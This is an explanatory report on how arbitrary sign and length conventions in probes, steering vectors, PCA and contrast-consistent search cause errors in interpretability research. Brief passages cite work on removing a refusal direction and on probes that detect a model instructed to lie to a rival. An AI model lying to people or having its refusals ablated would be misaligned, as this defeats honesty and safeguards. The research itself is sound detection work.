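# Arbitrary sign and scale conventions in linear representation research and the errors they cause

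## What a direction's sign and length do and do not mean

Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally. They often describe a concept such as truth, sentiment or refusal as a direction, which is an arrow in the space of numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. The data sometimes determine the arrow's length and its sign, which is the choice of which end counts as positive. Often, however, these depend on a label, a software default or a training penalty, and a different choice would have described the same network equally well. A claim that depends on such a choice is incomplete unless the choice is stated.

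### Activations and the vectors that researchers find in them

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, for each token position, it holds a list of numbers, the activation. In GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study, the list has 768 entries, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activation that runs from layer to layer is the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it, a view that later work credits to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, writes the update as

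new h = h + a + f,

where h is the activation, a the output of the layer's attention part and f the output of its feed-forward part. In the models Vicidomini measured, the two outputs typically accounted for the change in h to within about one part in ten million. Since layers work by addition, researchers can ask what happens when they add a vector of their own or take one away.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues counted 447 new papers using the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023 (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026). The claim that networks represent some features this way has a good deal of support and is hard to refute. There are counterexamples to the stronger claim that they represent every feature this way, such as the days of the week, which some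 models arrange in a circle.

Researchers look for these directions with several tools. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and compares the score with a threshold. The weights form a vector. To change what a model does, researchers multiply a steering vector by a signed number, the steering coefficient, and add the result to the model's activations. Many steering vectors are differences in means, the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 130 papers and found that plain addition is the most popular way to steer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites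 each activation as a sum of a few dictionary features, each made of an activation value and the decoder vector it multiplies. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

Sign and length mean different things for probe weights, steering vectors and decoder vectors. The three are easy to treat alike because they are all stored as lists with the same number of entries.

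### One activation and three versions of a vector

Take an activation with only two numbers, h = (3, 4), and a vector v = (2, 0). The opposite vector is −v = (−2, 0), and a version five times as long is 5v = (10, 0). The vectors v, −v and 5v all lie on the horizontal axis.

If the activation is (3, 4) and v is (2, 0), then v as a probe gives the score 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6, while −v gives −6 and 5v gives 30. As a steering vector with coefficient 1, v moves the activation to (5, 4), −v to (1, 4), and 5v to (13, 4).

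Researchers can also project a vector out, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along the vector's line. Wehner and colleagues give the formula as

h − [(h·v) / (v·v)] v,

where the dot stands for the same multiply-and-add as in the probe score. With v, the fraction is 6/4, so (3, 0) comes off and (0, 4) remains. With −v, the fraction is −6/4, and −6/4 times (−2, 0) is again (3, 0). With 5v, it is 30/100, and 30/100 times (10, 0) is (3, 0) once more. The reason is general. Replacing v by cv multiplies the top of the fraction by c, the bottom by c² and the vector outside by c, so c cancels whenever it is not zero.

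| Vector | Probe score | Activation after adding the vector | Activation after projecting it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (2, 0) | 6 | (5, 4) | (0, 4) |
| −v = (−2, 0) | −6 | (1, 4) | (0, 4) |
| 5v = (10, 0) | 30 | (13, 4) | (0, 4) |

Researchers can leave out the division by v·v only if they first scale the vector to length 1, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) does, because v·v is then 1. Applying the short formula to v at its original length would subtract 6 × (2, 0) and give (−9, 4). Multiplying v by five would expose the error, because the result would change to (−297, 4), but flipping v would not, because −v also gives (−9, 4).

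Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, build a general theory on differences of this sort. An added vector is a displacement with a sign and a length, but a vector that is projected out matters only as a line through the origin. Their leading case is the 2024 work by Andy Arditi and colleagues, which traced a model's refusals to a single direction. Arditi's group computed one difference in means, added it at its natural length in one experiment, and scaled it to length 1 and projected it out in another. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues accept each as valid but argue that the joint conclusion, a single refusal direction, is stronger than either experiment establishes. Reversing the vector's sign would not have changed the result of the projection, so that experiment is evidence about a line, while the addition is evidence about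 one direction along that line and a particular distance.

A ray, or half-line, falls between a line and a full vector because it has a sign but no length. In practice, the word "direction" covers all three. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), describes a feature's representation as moving outward along a ray as the feature grows more intense. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, count v and cv as the same direction for every nonzero c, including negative values, which makes a direction a line. On Olah's account, −v would lie on a different ray from v.

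The length of a probe is no guide to how far to push an activation. Suppose someone re-expresses a network so that the first number in every activation doubles, and h changes from (3, 4) to (6, 4). The steering vector must then double from (2, 0) to (4, 0) to have the same effect, while the probe's weight vector must halve from (2, 0) to (1, 0) to give the same score of 6. Larger activations therefore go with longer steering vectors but shorter probe weights.

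### The flip-and-rescale test

Following the example, a reader can check any published claim about a direction by replacing v everywhere the claim uses it, first with −v and then with 5v, and working out whether the claim still holds. Usually arithmetic is enough, without running the model again. The reader can then classify the claim as invariant, compensated or convention-dependent.

Some findings do not depend on a direction's sign or length. *From Behavior to Mechanism* projected a direction out at all 80 layers of a model and counted how many of 50 completions still "derailed", the behaviour under study. The count fell from 21 to 9, and in a second run, with a direction fitted on the other half of the data, from 23 to 5. Storing the vector with the opposite sign or at ten times the length would have given the same counts, provided it was normalised before being projected out. For the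 same reason, the counts can't show which sign of the direction produces derailing. The paper's evidence for that comes from a separate experiment, which added the vector at a range of strengths.

Compensated claims stay true when the vector is rescaled or flipped, provided another number changes to match. "Adding v with coefficient 1 moves (3, 4) to (5, 4)" remains true of 5v with coefficient 0.2 and of −v with coefficient −1. Venkatesh and Kurapath call this scaling ambiguity and regard it as unavoidable. A probe that answers "yes" when the score exceeds 4 makes the same decisions with 5v and a threshold of 20, or with −v and the rule that the score must fall below −4. A dictionary feature with vector (2, 0) and activation value 1.5 contributes (3, 0) to the activation, as does one with vector (10, 0) and value 0.3. Flipping the vector to (−2, 0) would require a value of −1.5, but most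 sparse autoencoders do not allow negative activation values. If a paper gives a steering coefficient without the vector's length, readers cannot calculate how far the intervention moves the activation.

Researchers can define the coefficient so that the vector's length doesn't matter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the vector to length 1, then multiplies it by a chosen fraction of the activation's length, called the relative strength. Since h = (3, 4) has length 5, a relative strength of 0.4 adds (2, 0) to it, whether the researcher starts from v or 5v. The paper uses relative strength because activation lengths differ so much between layers and model families that one fixed coefficient would have almost no effect in one place and overwhelm the model in another. The vector's sign still changes the result, which is (5, 4) starting from v and (1, 4)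 starting from −v.

Convention-dependent claims change under the test or have no meaning until someone states a rule. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026), a study of how conversation history affects language models, describes changes in a model's internal state as rotations in a plane spanned by two perpendicular vectors. The researchers fix the first vector, but two opposite vectors qualify equally well as the second, and swapping one for the other turns every clockwise rotation into a counter-clockwise one. They note this ambiguity and choose the sign that makes counter-clockwise mean that the phenomenon under study is present. Because they state this rule, readers can interpret the rotations. The reference states used to set the sign turn counter-clockwise because of the rule, so their rotation is not evidence for anything, but whether other states turn the same way is an empirical question.

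AUC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, depends on a direction's sign but not its length. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Multiplying every score by five preserves the ranking and therefore the AUC. Reversing the sign of every score turns an AUC of a into 1 − a, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a study of lie detection. A probe with an AUC of 0.08 therefore separates the two classes as well as one with an AUC of 0.92, but ranks them in the wrong order.

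### Reversals and lengths that carry information

An AUC far below 0.5 sometimes means only that someone chose the wrong sign for the direction. A global flip, which replaces the vector with its negative everywhere, then brings the AUC above 0.5. The flip changes only how we describe the model.

In a single figure, a context reversal looks much like a global sign flip. In a context reversal, one fixed direction relates to a concept in opposite ways in two kinds of input, which is a fact about the model. Vicidomini found a truth direction from affirmative statements and then tried it on negated ones, such as "The Sun is not a star". Its AUC was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A global flip would change these to 0.019 and 0.921, so neither sign gets both groups right, and the opposition between the groups is invariant. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*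 (2026) describes the same pattern, along with a second, more general direction that tracks truth with or without negation. In Vicidomini's data, a general direction of this kind reached an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

A context reversal is specific to a direction and need not affect every direction that seems to measure the same concept. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to report a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Under one wording of the instructions, a probe fitted to ally conversations made no errors on further ally conversations but had an AUC of 0.080 for the true bit on rival ones. Flipping its sign would have made it wrong on all of those further ally conversations. Another probe, fitted to the same model under a different wording and not refitted, was just as accurate on ally conversations and had an AUC of 0.986 on the same rival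 conversations.

A direction's length can also be a convention or carry information. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance in a set of activations, normally returns vectors whose length is set to 1 by convention, whatever the network. A difference in means has a length that comes from the data. Suppose two pairs of examples give the differences (2, 0) and (2, 0). Their average has length 2. If the differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), with a length of about 1.41, and if they are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the average is zero. Each single difference has length 2 in all three cases, so the average is shorter only when the pairs differ in direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in real data. Single differences had similar lengths across datasets, while the lengths of the averages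 varied widely because of cancellation.

Rescaling the average to length 1 discards that information. A statement about the average's length is convention-dependent by the flip-and-rescale test, but it is fine as long as the report states that the average has not been rescaled. The reader also needs a length to compare it with, since a length of 1.41 means little without the fact that the single differences had length 2.

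The design of the network makes some other lengths arbitrary. In attention, which moves information between a transformer's tokens, each head computes query and key vectors and compares them by their dot product. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every dot product unchanged, and so the model's output too. Yao and colleagues conclude that a key's length depends on how the model's parameters are written and is not a property of the function the model computes. This rescaling doesn't change the residual stream, so this objection doesn't apply to lengths there.

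When a researcher adds a vector to an activation, the vector's length affects both the direction and the length of the result. Adding 5v to h turns the activation towards the horizontal axis and stretches it from length 5 to about 13.6. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) separates these effects by including methods that restore the original length after the turn, which in this example would bring (13, 4) back to about (4.8, 1.5). A behavioural effect that appears only at a large coefficient could come from the turn or from the stretch, and researchers cannot tell which from a plain sweep over coefficients.

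### Acknowledged errors, demonstrated artefacts and undeclared dependence

A claim can depend on a convention and still be correct. How serious a case is depends on what has been shown and by whom, and this report uses three labels to mark these differences.

Vicidomini retracted an earlier interpretation, "truth as phase", which placed truth in a two-dimensional plane and treated falsehood as a rotation within it. Any negative number on the main axis of such a plane has an angle of 180 degrees by definition, so a change of sign looks like a half-turn. In artificial data with a sign change and no rotation, the angle still separated the two classes. On real statements, the angle reached an AUC of 0.928, no better than the 0.938 of the ordinary score.

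A demonstrated artefact is a result that an experiment has traced to the choice of sign or scale, whether or not anyone has withdrawn a claim. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports one. Its authors steered Qwen3 models of several sizes with raw, unnormalised vectors at a fixed coefficient, as is common practice, and the effect grew steadily with model size, which looked like a scaling law. However, the length of the vector relative to the activation varied between 0.12 and 0.27 across models, with no clear relation to size, so the same coefficient produced interventions of different relative strength. The authors attribute the apparent scaling law to that mismatch.

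The weakest label, undeclared dependence, applies to a claim that rests on an unstated convention, though the claim may well be true. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering vectors from differences in means with vectors from principal component analysis, whose sign is arbitrary, and their description of the extraction gives no rule for choosing it. For sentiment in a Llama model, the cosine between the two vectors, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, was −0.54. The paper describes them as "pointing in nearly opposite directions". Reversing the second vector would change the cosine to +0.54 and the angle from about 123 degrees to about 57. The broader observation that the two methods find different directions holds for either sign, because the absolute value of the cosine was between 0.08 and 0.54 across all the traits and models tested, well below 1. The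 paper also reports that the two sentiment vectors had almost the same effect on the model's output. Only another steering run could show whether that would hold with the second vector reversed.

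## How each extraction method sets the sign and the length

Difference in means, PCA and logistic regression (a common way to train a probe) can all start from the same pairs of examples, but each determines the sign and length of its vector differently.

| Method | Source of the sign | Source of the length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Which examples the researcher labels positive | The data |
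| Logistic regression, overlapping classes | Which class the researcher codes as 1 | The data and any penalty |
| Logistic regression, separable classes | Which class the researcher codes as 1 | The penalty, or the moment training stops |
| PCA | The software, until someone corrects it with labels | Always 1, by convention |

### Difference in means

Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" reverses the direction of a difference-in-means vector but doesn't change its length. For questions about taking ten dollars now or a hundred next week, the vector points towards impatience if the researcher labels impatient answers positive, and towards patience otherwise.

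The vector's length is the distance between the two class averages, so adding it with a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that it is also the constant shift that minimizes the average squared distance between each shifted negative activation and its positive partner. Neither the sign nor the length is arbitrary once the researcher has chosen the labels.

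A formula gives the amount by which disagreement between pairs shortens the vector. If d is the difference for one pair and θ the angle between d and the average difference, then

length of the average = mean of (length of d × cos θ).

A cosine is never above 1, so the average cannot be longer than the typical difference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, derives the same bound from Jensen's inequality and compares the two lengths on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector on the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the first case and below 0.25 in the second.

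The same coefficient therefore gives a shorter push where the pairs disagree. This affects the thesis's ranking of datasets, which uses the slope of the steering effect against the coefficient. A short vector lowers a dataset's rank even if steering works just as well per unit of distance. The thesis also reports the share of test examples that steering moved the wrong way, which ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. This share depends less on length, because shortening a small push should not change which way it moves an example. It was also higher where the pairs disagreed, which supports the thesis's conclusion that disagreement itself makes steering unreliable.

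Labelling mistakes can also shorten or reverse the vector. Swapping the labels in a random 10% of pairs shortens the expected vector by 20% without changing its direction. At 50% the expected vector is zero, and above 50% it reverses.

### Logistic regression

A logistic regression probe turns its score into a probability,

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w holds the weights and b is a constant. The researcher codes one class as 1 and the other as 0, and the weights point towards the class coded 1. Exchanging the codes changes w to −w and b to −b, which gives the same classifier with its outputs renamed.

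The length of w sets how steeply the probability rises as an activation moves along the direction. When the classes overlap, a very long w produces some confident wrong predictions, which greatly increase the training loss, so the loss is lowest at a finite length. When a direction separates the classes perfectly, lengthening w makes every correct prediction more confident, so the loss keeps falling. The final length then depends on a penalty for large weights (a regularizer) or on when training stops.

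A logistic probe with a single weight w, trained on one positive example at +1 and one negative example at −1, has a mean loss of ln(1 + e^−w). A penalty of strength λ adds λw²/2. The best weight is about 1.6 with λ = 0.1, 3.4 with λ = 0.01 and 5.2 with λ = 0.001. All three probes classify both examples correctly and have an AUC of 1, and their lengths differ only because the penalty strength differs.

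Data in this field are often separable because activations have so many entries. The thesis trained its probes on 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each. When there are more dimensions than examples, some direction separates the classes for almost any assignment of labels, including a random one.

The penalty and the stopping time also affect the direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models*, note that on separable data a probe tends towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the closest examples of the two classes, as its penalty vanishes. At the other extreme, a single training step from zero weights moves the probe exactly along the difference in means if the classes are equally large. This is because every example starts with a predicted probability of one half, so the step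 adds half of each positive activation and subtracts half of each negative one. Im and Li make the same observation and add that later steps can move the probe far from the difference in means.

Because the raw length of probe weights means little, researchers who steer with them often replace it. Im and Li follow an earlier method, inference-time intervention, and set the vector's length to the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. On questions about corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction), this vector had about the same direction as the difference in means but was far shorter.

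Differences in vector length complicate Im and Li's main comparison. They tested each method with coefficients between 0.5 and 3, but the difference in means kept its natural length while the PCA vectors had length 1. The difference in means scored highest on all seven behaviours. For refusal, its average probability of the target answer was 87.5%, against 79.2% for the classifier and 64.5% for PCA. The paper states its length rules, so readers can see that the ranking compares each method's combination of direction and length. Only a rerun at equal lengths could show how much of the gap comes from direction.

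### Why PCA needs one bit from the labels

PCA has to fix the vector's length in advance, since a longer vector would always give larger scores and more variance. The scores along v and −v have the same variance, so both vectors are correct answers, and the software returns one of them.

Software can make the choice of sign repeatable, for example by requiring the entry with the largest absolute value to be positive. Such a rule is unrelated to the concept, and a small change in the data can flip the sign. Suppose one fit gives (0.72, −0.69), and a second fit on slightly different data finds the line through (0.69, −0.72). The rule turns the second vector into (−0.69, 0.72), so the cosine between the two vectors is about −1 even though the lines almost coincide. The sign can also flip if a new software version adopts a different rule.

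Vicidomini uses a close relative of PCA, a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the raw differences between true and false statements, and proves that relabelling the pairs cannot change the line it finds. Let A and B be the activations for the two statements in a pair. The difference d is A − B if the researcher labels A true, and B − A otherwise. The first SVD direction is the unit vector v that maximises

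sum over pairs of (d·v)².

Swapping the labels in one pair replaces its difference d by −d. Since (−d·v)² = (d·v)², the sum of these squares over all pairs stays the same for every v, and so does the line that maximises it. The remaining directions also stay the same, because they follow from the matrix DᵀD, where D has the differences as its rows. This matrix is the sum of the products ddᵀ, and each product is the same for d and −d.

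Swapping the labels in one pair changes the difference in means but not the line the SVD finds. For example, two pairs have differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). The squares add up to 8 along the first axis and 2 along the second, and the SVD returns (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The difference in means is (2, 0). Swapping the labels in the second pair changes its difference to (−2, 1). The sums of squares and the SVD line stay the same, but the difference in means becomes (0, 1).

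The SVD returns the same line for all 2⁴⁵ possible labellings of 45 pairs, so the line doesn't determine which end means "true". Vicidomini gets that one bit of information from the labels of the training examples, and uses the labels again to calculate the AUC. Vicidomini doesn't call the method unsupervised, because writing the pairs already requires knowing which statement is true.

The lemma also explains the result of a control experiment in which Vicidomini swapped "true" and "false" at random within the 45 pairs and repeated the whole procedure 200 times, including the choice of the best layer. The line at each layer stayed the same, and only its orientation and the test labels became random. The AUC averaged 0.588, compared with 0.938 for the real labels. The average was somewhat above chance because the procedure picks the best of many layers.

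The SVD returns a vector of length 1, but the lengths of the input differences still affect its direction. The SVD squares each term, so a difference twice as long counts four times as much. When Vicidomini rescaled all the differences to the same length in four models, the resulting lines were nearly the same as before, with absolute cosines between 0.966 and 0.984. The AUC on held-out pairs changed by at most 0.016.

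### How representation engineering chooses the sign

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, popularised PCA as a way to find directions for concepts such as honesty. They call the first principal component a reading vector and set its sign by projecting the training examples onto it and checking whether those labelled positive tend to score high or low.

*Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024) adapts the project's code. For each group of alternatives, the program checks whether the one labelled positive has the highest or lowest score. If it has the lowest score more often than the highest, the sign is −1, and otherwise it is +1. A tie therefore leaves the solver's arbitrary sign in place. The program stores the sign separately from the vector, and the function that scores new activations does not apply it, so anyone using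 those scores has to multiply by the sign themselves.

Zou and colleagues used very few labelled examples to choose the sign and the best layer in their tests on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. In one version they used 25 exam questions, in another they used five examples written by a model, and in a third they reused the six examples they had extracted the direction from. They describe the extraction as unsupervised and say that they use labels to select the layer and direction.

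Setting the sign from a few examples is reliable for a strong direction but risky for a weak one. If a direction ranks 60% of pairs correctly, a majority vote over 25 independent pairs picks the wrong sign about 15% of the time. With five pairs, it picks the wrong sign about 32% of the time.

Other PCA methods also need a way to choose the sign. EleutherAI describes using labels to choose the sign of the top component of differences between contrasting statements. In *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, vgel, the developer of the open-source library repeng, tells users that a positive coefficient makes a model act like the positive examples in the dataset. PCA alone can't guarantee this, so the library has to use the "positive" and "negative" fields that users fill in for each pair to set the sign.

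A wrong sign changes the result when researchers add the vector v to an activation, but not when they project v out. Zou and colleagues also use a piecewise operation that adds v when the activation's score along v is positive and subtracts v when the score is negative. This operation gives the same result if v is replaced with −v, but the result still depends on the length of v.

### Centring and the order of subtraction

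Standard PCA differs from Vicidomini's SVD in one step. It first centres the data, which means subtracting their average. When the data are differences that all run from negative to positive, their average m is the difference in means, and for n pairs

sum of ddᵀ = sum of (d − m)(d − m)ᵀ + n mmᵀ.

The SVD uses the left side, while PCA uses only the first term on the right, because centring removes the part that contains the difference in means.

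In the example with differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA returns the vertical axis, perpendicular to the difference in means. Vicidomini's lemma no longer applies after this centring. Swapping the labels in the second pair changes the average to (0, 1) and the centred differences to (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so PCA returns the horizontal axis.

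Zou and colleagues avoid most of this problem by reversing every other difference when they study functions such as honesty, so the average difference is close to zero and centring removes little. For concepts, they can subtract unlabelled examples in random pairs, which has a similar effect. They report that shuffling before the subtraction increases the variance that PCA captures. They present this as an empirical observation, but it follows from the equation if the shuffling changes the order within pairs.

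Im and Li define the representation engineering vector without reversing every other difference, so all their differences run from negative to positive. They then consider an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector, and conclude that PCA fails because the differences have no variance. If every other difference were reversed, the same data would vary only along that vector, and PCA would find its line exactly. The objection therefore applies to Im and Li's definition but not to the formula in Zou and colleagues' paper.

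The order of subtraction may also affect the experiments. In the corrigibility data, Im and Li found that the positive and negative activations differed in a direction almost perpendicular to the PCA vector, which can happen when PCA centres differences that all point the same way. Their broader conclusion about PCA depends on an order of subtraction that they do not discuss, though PCA might still do worse if the reversals were restored.

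### Two faults in repeng

In *Two bugs in repeng*, a repeng user, bamdad, reported an extreme case of the centring problem. To build a vector for a single concept, bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of baseline words. If p is the activation for the fixed prompt and n the activation for one of the others, each difference is p − n, and the average difference is p minus the average n. Subtracting this average from each difference cancels p, leaving only the variation among the baseline words.

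Consistent with the algebra, the vector from repeng had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative activations alone at every layer. The repeng vectors from two halves of the data agreed poorly, with a stability of about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means. bamdad limits the report to this design, in which the positive prompt is constant, and makes no claim about ordinary uses of the library.

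The second fault is that repeng did not fix the random seed. For activations of the usual size, its default settings select an approximate PCA solver that starts from random values, so identical data gave a different vector on each run. For strong concepts the change was too small to notice, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. bamdad proposed a one-line fix that selects the exact solver.

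Both faults are errors in the line, not the sign. In the first, the library returns the wrong line, so reversing the vector does not recover the concept. In the second, a change of sign alone would give a cosine of −1 between runs, but the cosines are 0.52 and 0.90, which correspond to angles of about 59 and 26 degrees.

### Probe weights with the opposite sign to the class difference

Even a correctly oriented probe can have individual weights whose signs look wrong. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and positive examples are higher than negative ones by 1 on the first and by 0.3 on the second. The difference in means is (1, 0.3). Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If both classes follow a normal distribution, the best linear probe multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which gives

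w = (1 − 0.9 × 0.3, 0.3 − 0.9 × 1) / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ (3.84, −3.16).

The second number has a negative weight in the probe even though it is higher in the positive class. The two numbers share most of their random variation, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that noise and only a little of the class difference. The probe's AUC is about 0.89, compared with 0.76 for the first number alone. Changing the second weight to +3.16, to match the sign of the class difference, would lower the AUC to 0.69.

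Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned brain imaging researchers about this in 2014. They distinguished a classifier's weights, which extract a signal, from the pattern that the signal produces in the data. To convert the weights into the pattern, Sadeghi and Becker multiply them by the covariance matrix of all the activations. In the example, with classes of equal size, the result is (1.72, 0.52). This is the difference in means multiplied by 1.72, so both signs are positive again.

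We therefore can't tell from the sign of a single weight whether that entry of the activation rises or falls with the concept. But for a probe of this kind, the dot product of the whole weight vector with the difference in means is always positive, so the angle between them is always below 90 degrees. In the example, the dot product is about 2.89 and the angle is about 56 degrees.

The negative weight becomes a problem when someone steers with the probe. Adding w to an activation lowers its second number, although positive examples have a higher second number than negative examples. A step of length 1 along w is also about 2.9 standard deviations of the activations in that direction, while a step of the same length along the difference in means is 0.8. The probe works well because the activations vary so little along w, but this also means that a short step along w takes them outside their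 normal range.

### Why the best probe is not the best steering direction

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this happens in language models. They constructed a series of directions running from a probe to the difference in means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1.

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ is the within-class covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the direction fully accounts for the covariance, as the best probe does in the two-number example. With a very large λ, it becomes the difference in means. In that example, the second weight is negative below λ = 2 and positive above it, so changing the regularization alone can reverse the sign of a weight.

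The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations, so Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry. τ is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in their Gemma model. Setting λ = 1 in both would therefore mean about 100τ in Llama, which gives a direction near the difference in means, and less than 0.001τ in Gemma, which gives a direction near the probe's.

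The study tested directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in reviews on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The researchers measured each direction as a probe by its AUC on held-out texts, and steered by adding it at a chosen relative strength. For truthfulness, they measured how much the true answer gained on the best false one, and for sentiment, the change in the odds of positive words over negative ones. Stronger steering also disturbs the model more, so they compared directions at equal side effects, defined as the average change in next-word predictions on neutral sentences.

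In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was closer to the covariance-adjusted end than the best steering direction was. Probes worked best near λ = τ, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in means reached 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ. When the researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the best probe was again closer to the covariance-adjusted end in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth.

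How well the best probe steered, compared with the difference in means, varied by concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of that effect, and a direction between the two did better still, by 27% to 56%. Most of this gain seems to come from a mismatch between the texts used for probing and those used for steering. When the researchers matched the texts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but the best probe and the best steering direction remained different.

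These results fit the explanation based on weights and patterns. Sadeghi and Becker correctly predicted the range of the best steering directions in all six cases by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference in means changes behaviour. However, they calculated their probes from a formula, so the results may not carry over exactly to logistic regression probes trained in the usual way. The two directions differed less for a third concept, whether the model lacks a correct answer. Here they steered the models towards "unknown" and looked at wrong answers that varied from one sample to the next. In Llama, the difference in means turned an extra 44% of these answers into abstentions, and the probe turned an extra 32%. The figures were 30% and 28% in Qwen, and 18% for both directions in Gemma.

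Steering vectors and probes also need different treatment when researchers move them between models, much as doubling an activation entry doubles a steering vector's entry but halves a probe's. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. They moved steering vectors with the map from the source model to the target, and probes with the transpose of the map from the target to the source. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering vectors, which were differences in means, kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own vectors. This was a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by their preset criteria. Some of the loss in steering may also come from the maps themselves.

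## Probes scored under whichever sign does better

PCA returns a line, and someone has to use labels to decide which end means "true". Contrast-consistent search (CCS) has the same problem. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) as a way to learn what a model knows without any labels. It was meant to work even when the model's output is false and people cannot check it. CCS trains a linear probe on unlabelled activations, but the training does not determine which sign means "true". Burns and colleagues used the labels of each test set to choose the sign, and reported doing so.

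### How contrast-consistent search works

For each yes-no question, the researchers write a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One statement in each pair is true, but CCS does not use the correct answer. They run both statements through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ because one statement ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", and the second number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The cat question gives (1, 1) for "Yes" and (−1, −1) for "No", while "Are cats reptiles?" gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The "Yes" average is (1,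 0) and the "No" average is (−1, 0). After subtraction, true statements are at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1), whatever their last word.

The probe turns each activation into a probability with the same formula as logistic regression. If p₊ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p₋ the one for the "No" statement, the training loss for a pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)²

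confidence loss = (the smaller of p₊ and p₋)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always gave 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Burns and colleagues train the probe from ten random starting points and keep the one with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they average p₊ and 1 − p₋ and compare the result with 0.5.

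### What the loss leaves open

Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and constant turns every p into 1 − p. The consistency loss stays the same, because the quantity inside the square only changes sign. If p₊ and p₋ add up to 1, the confidence loss also stays the same, because 1 − p₊ equals p₋ and 1 − p₋ equals p₊. In the example, the weights (0, 2) give true statements a probability of 0.88 and false ones 0.12, and the weights (0, −2) swap these probabilities. Both probes have a loss of about 0.014, even though they disagree on every question.

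The symmetry is not exact when the probabilities don't add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, but reversal changes them to 0.1 and 0.8, which give a loss of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, explain that the confidence loss measures only how close outputs are to 0, not how close they are to 1. They correct this by squaring the smallest of p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋.

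Even the uncorrected loss contains no information about which statement in a pair is true, because swapping p₊ and p₋ leaves both terms unchanged but changes the answer from "Yes" to "No".

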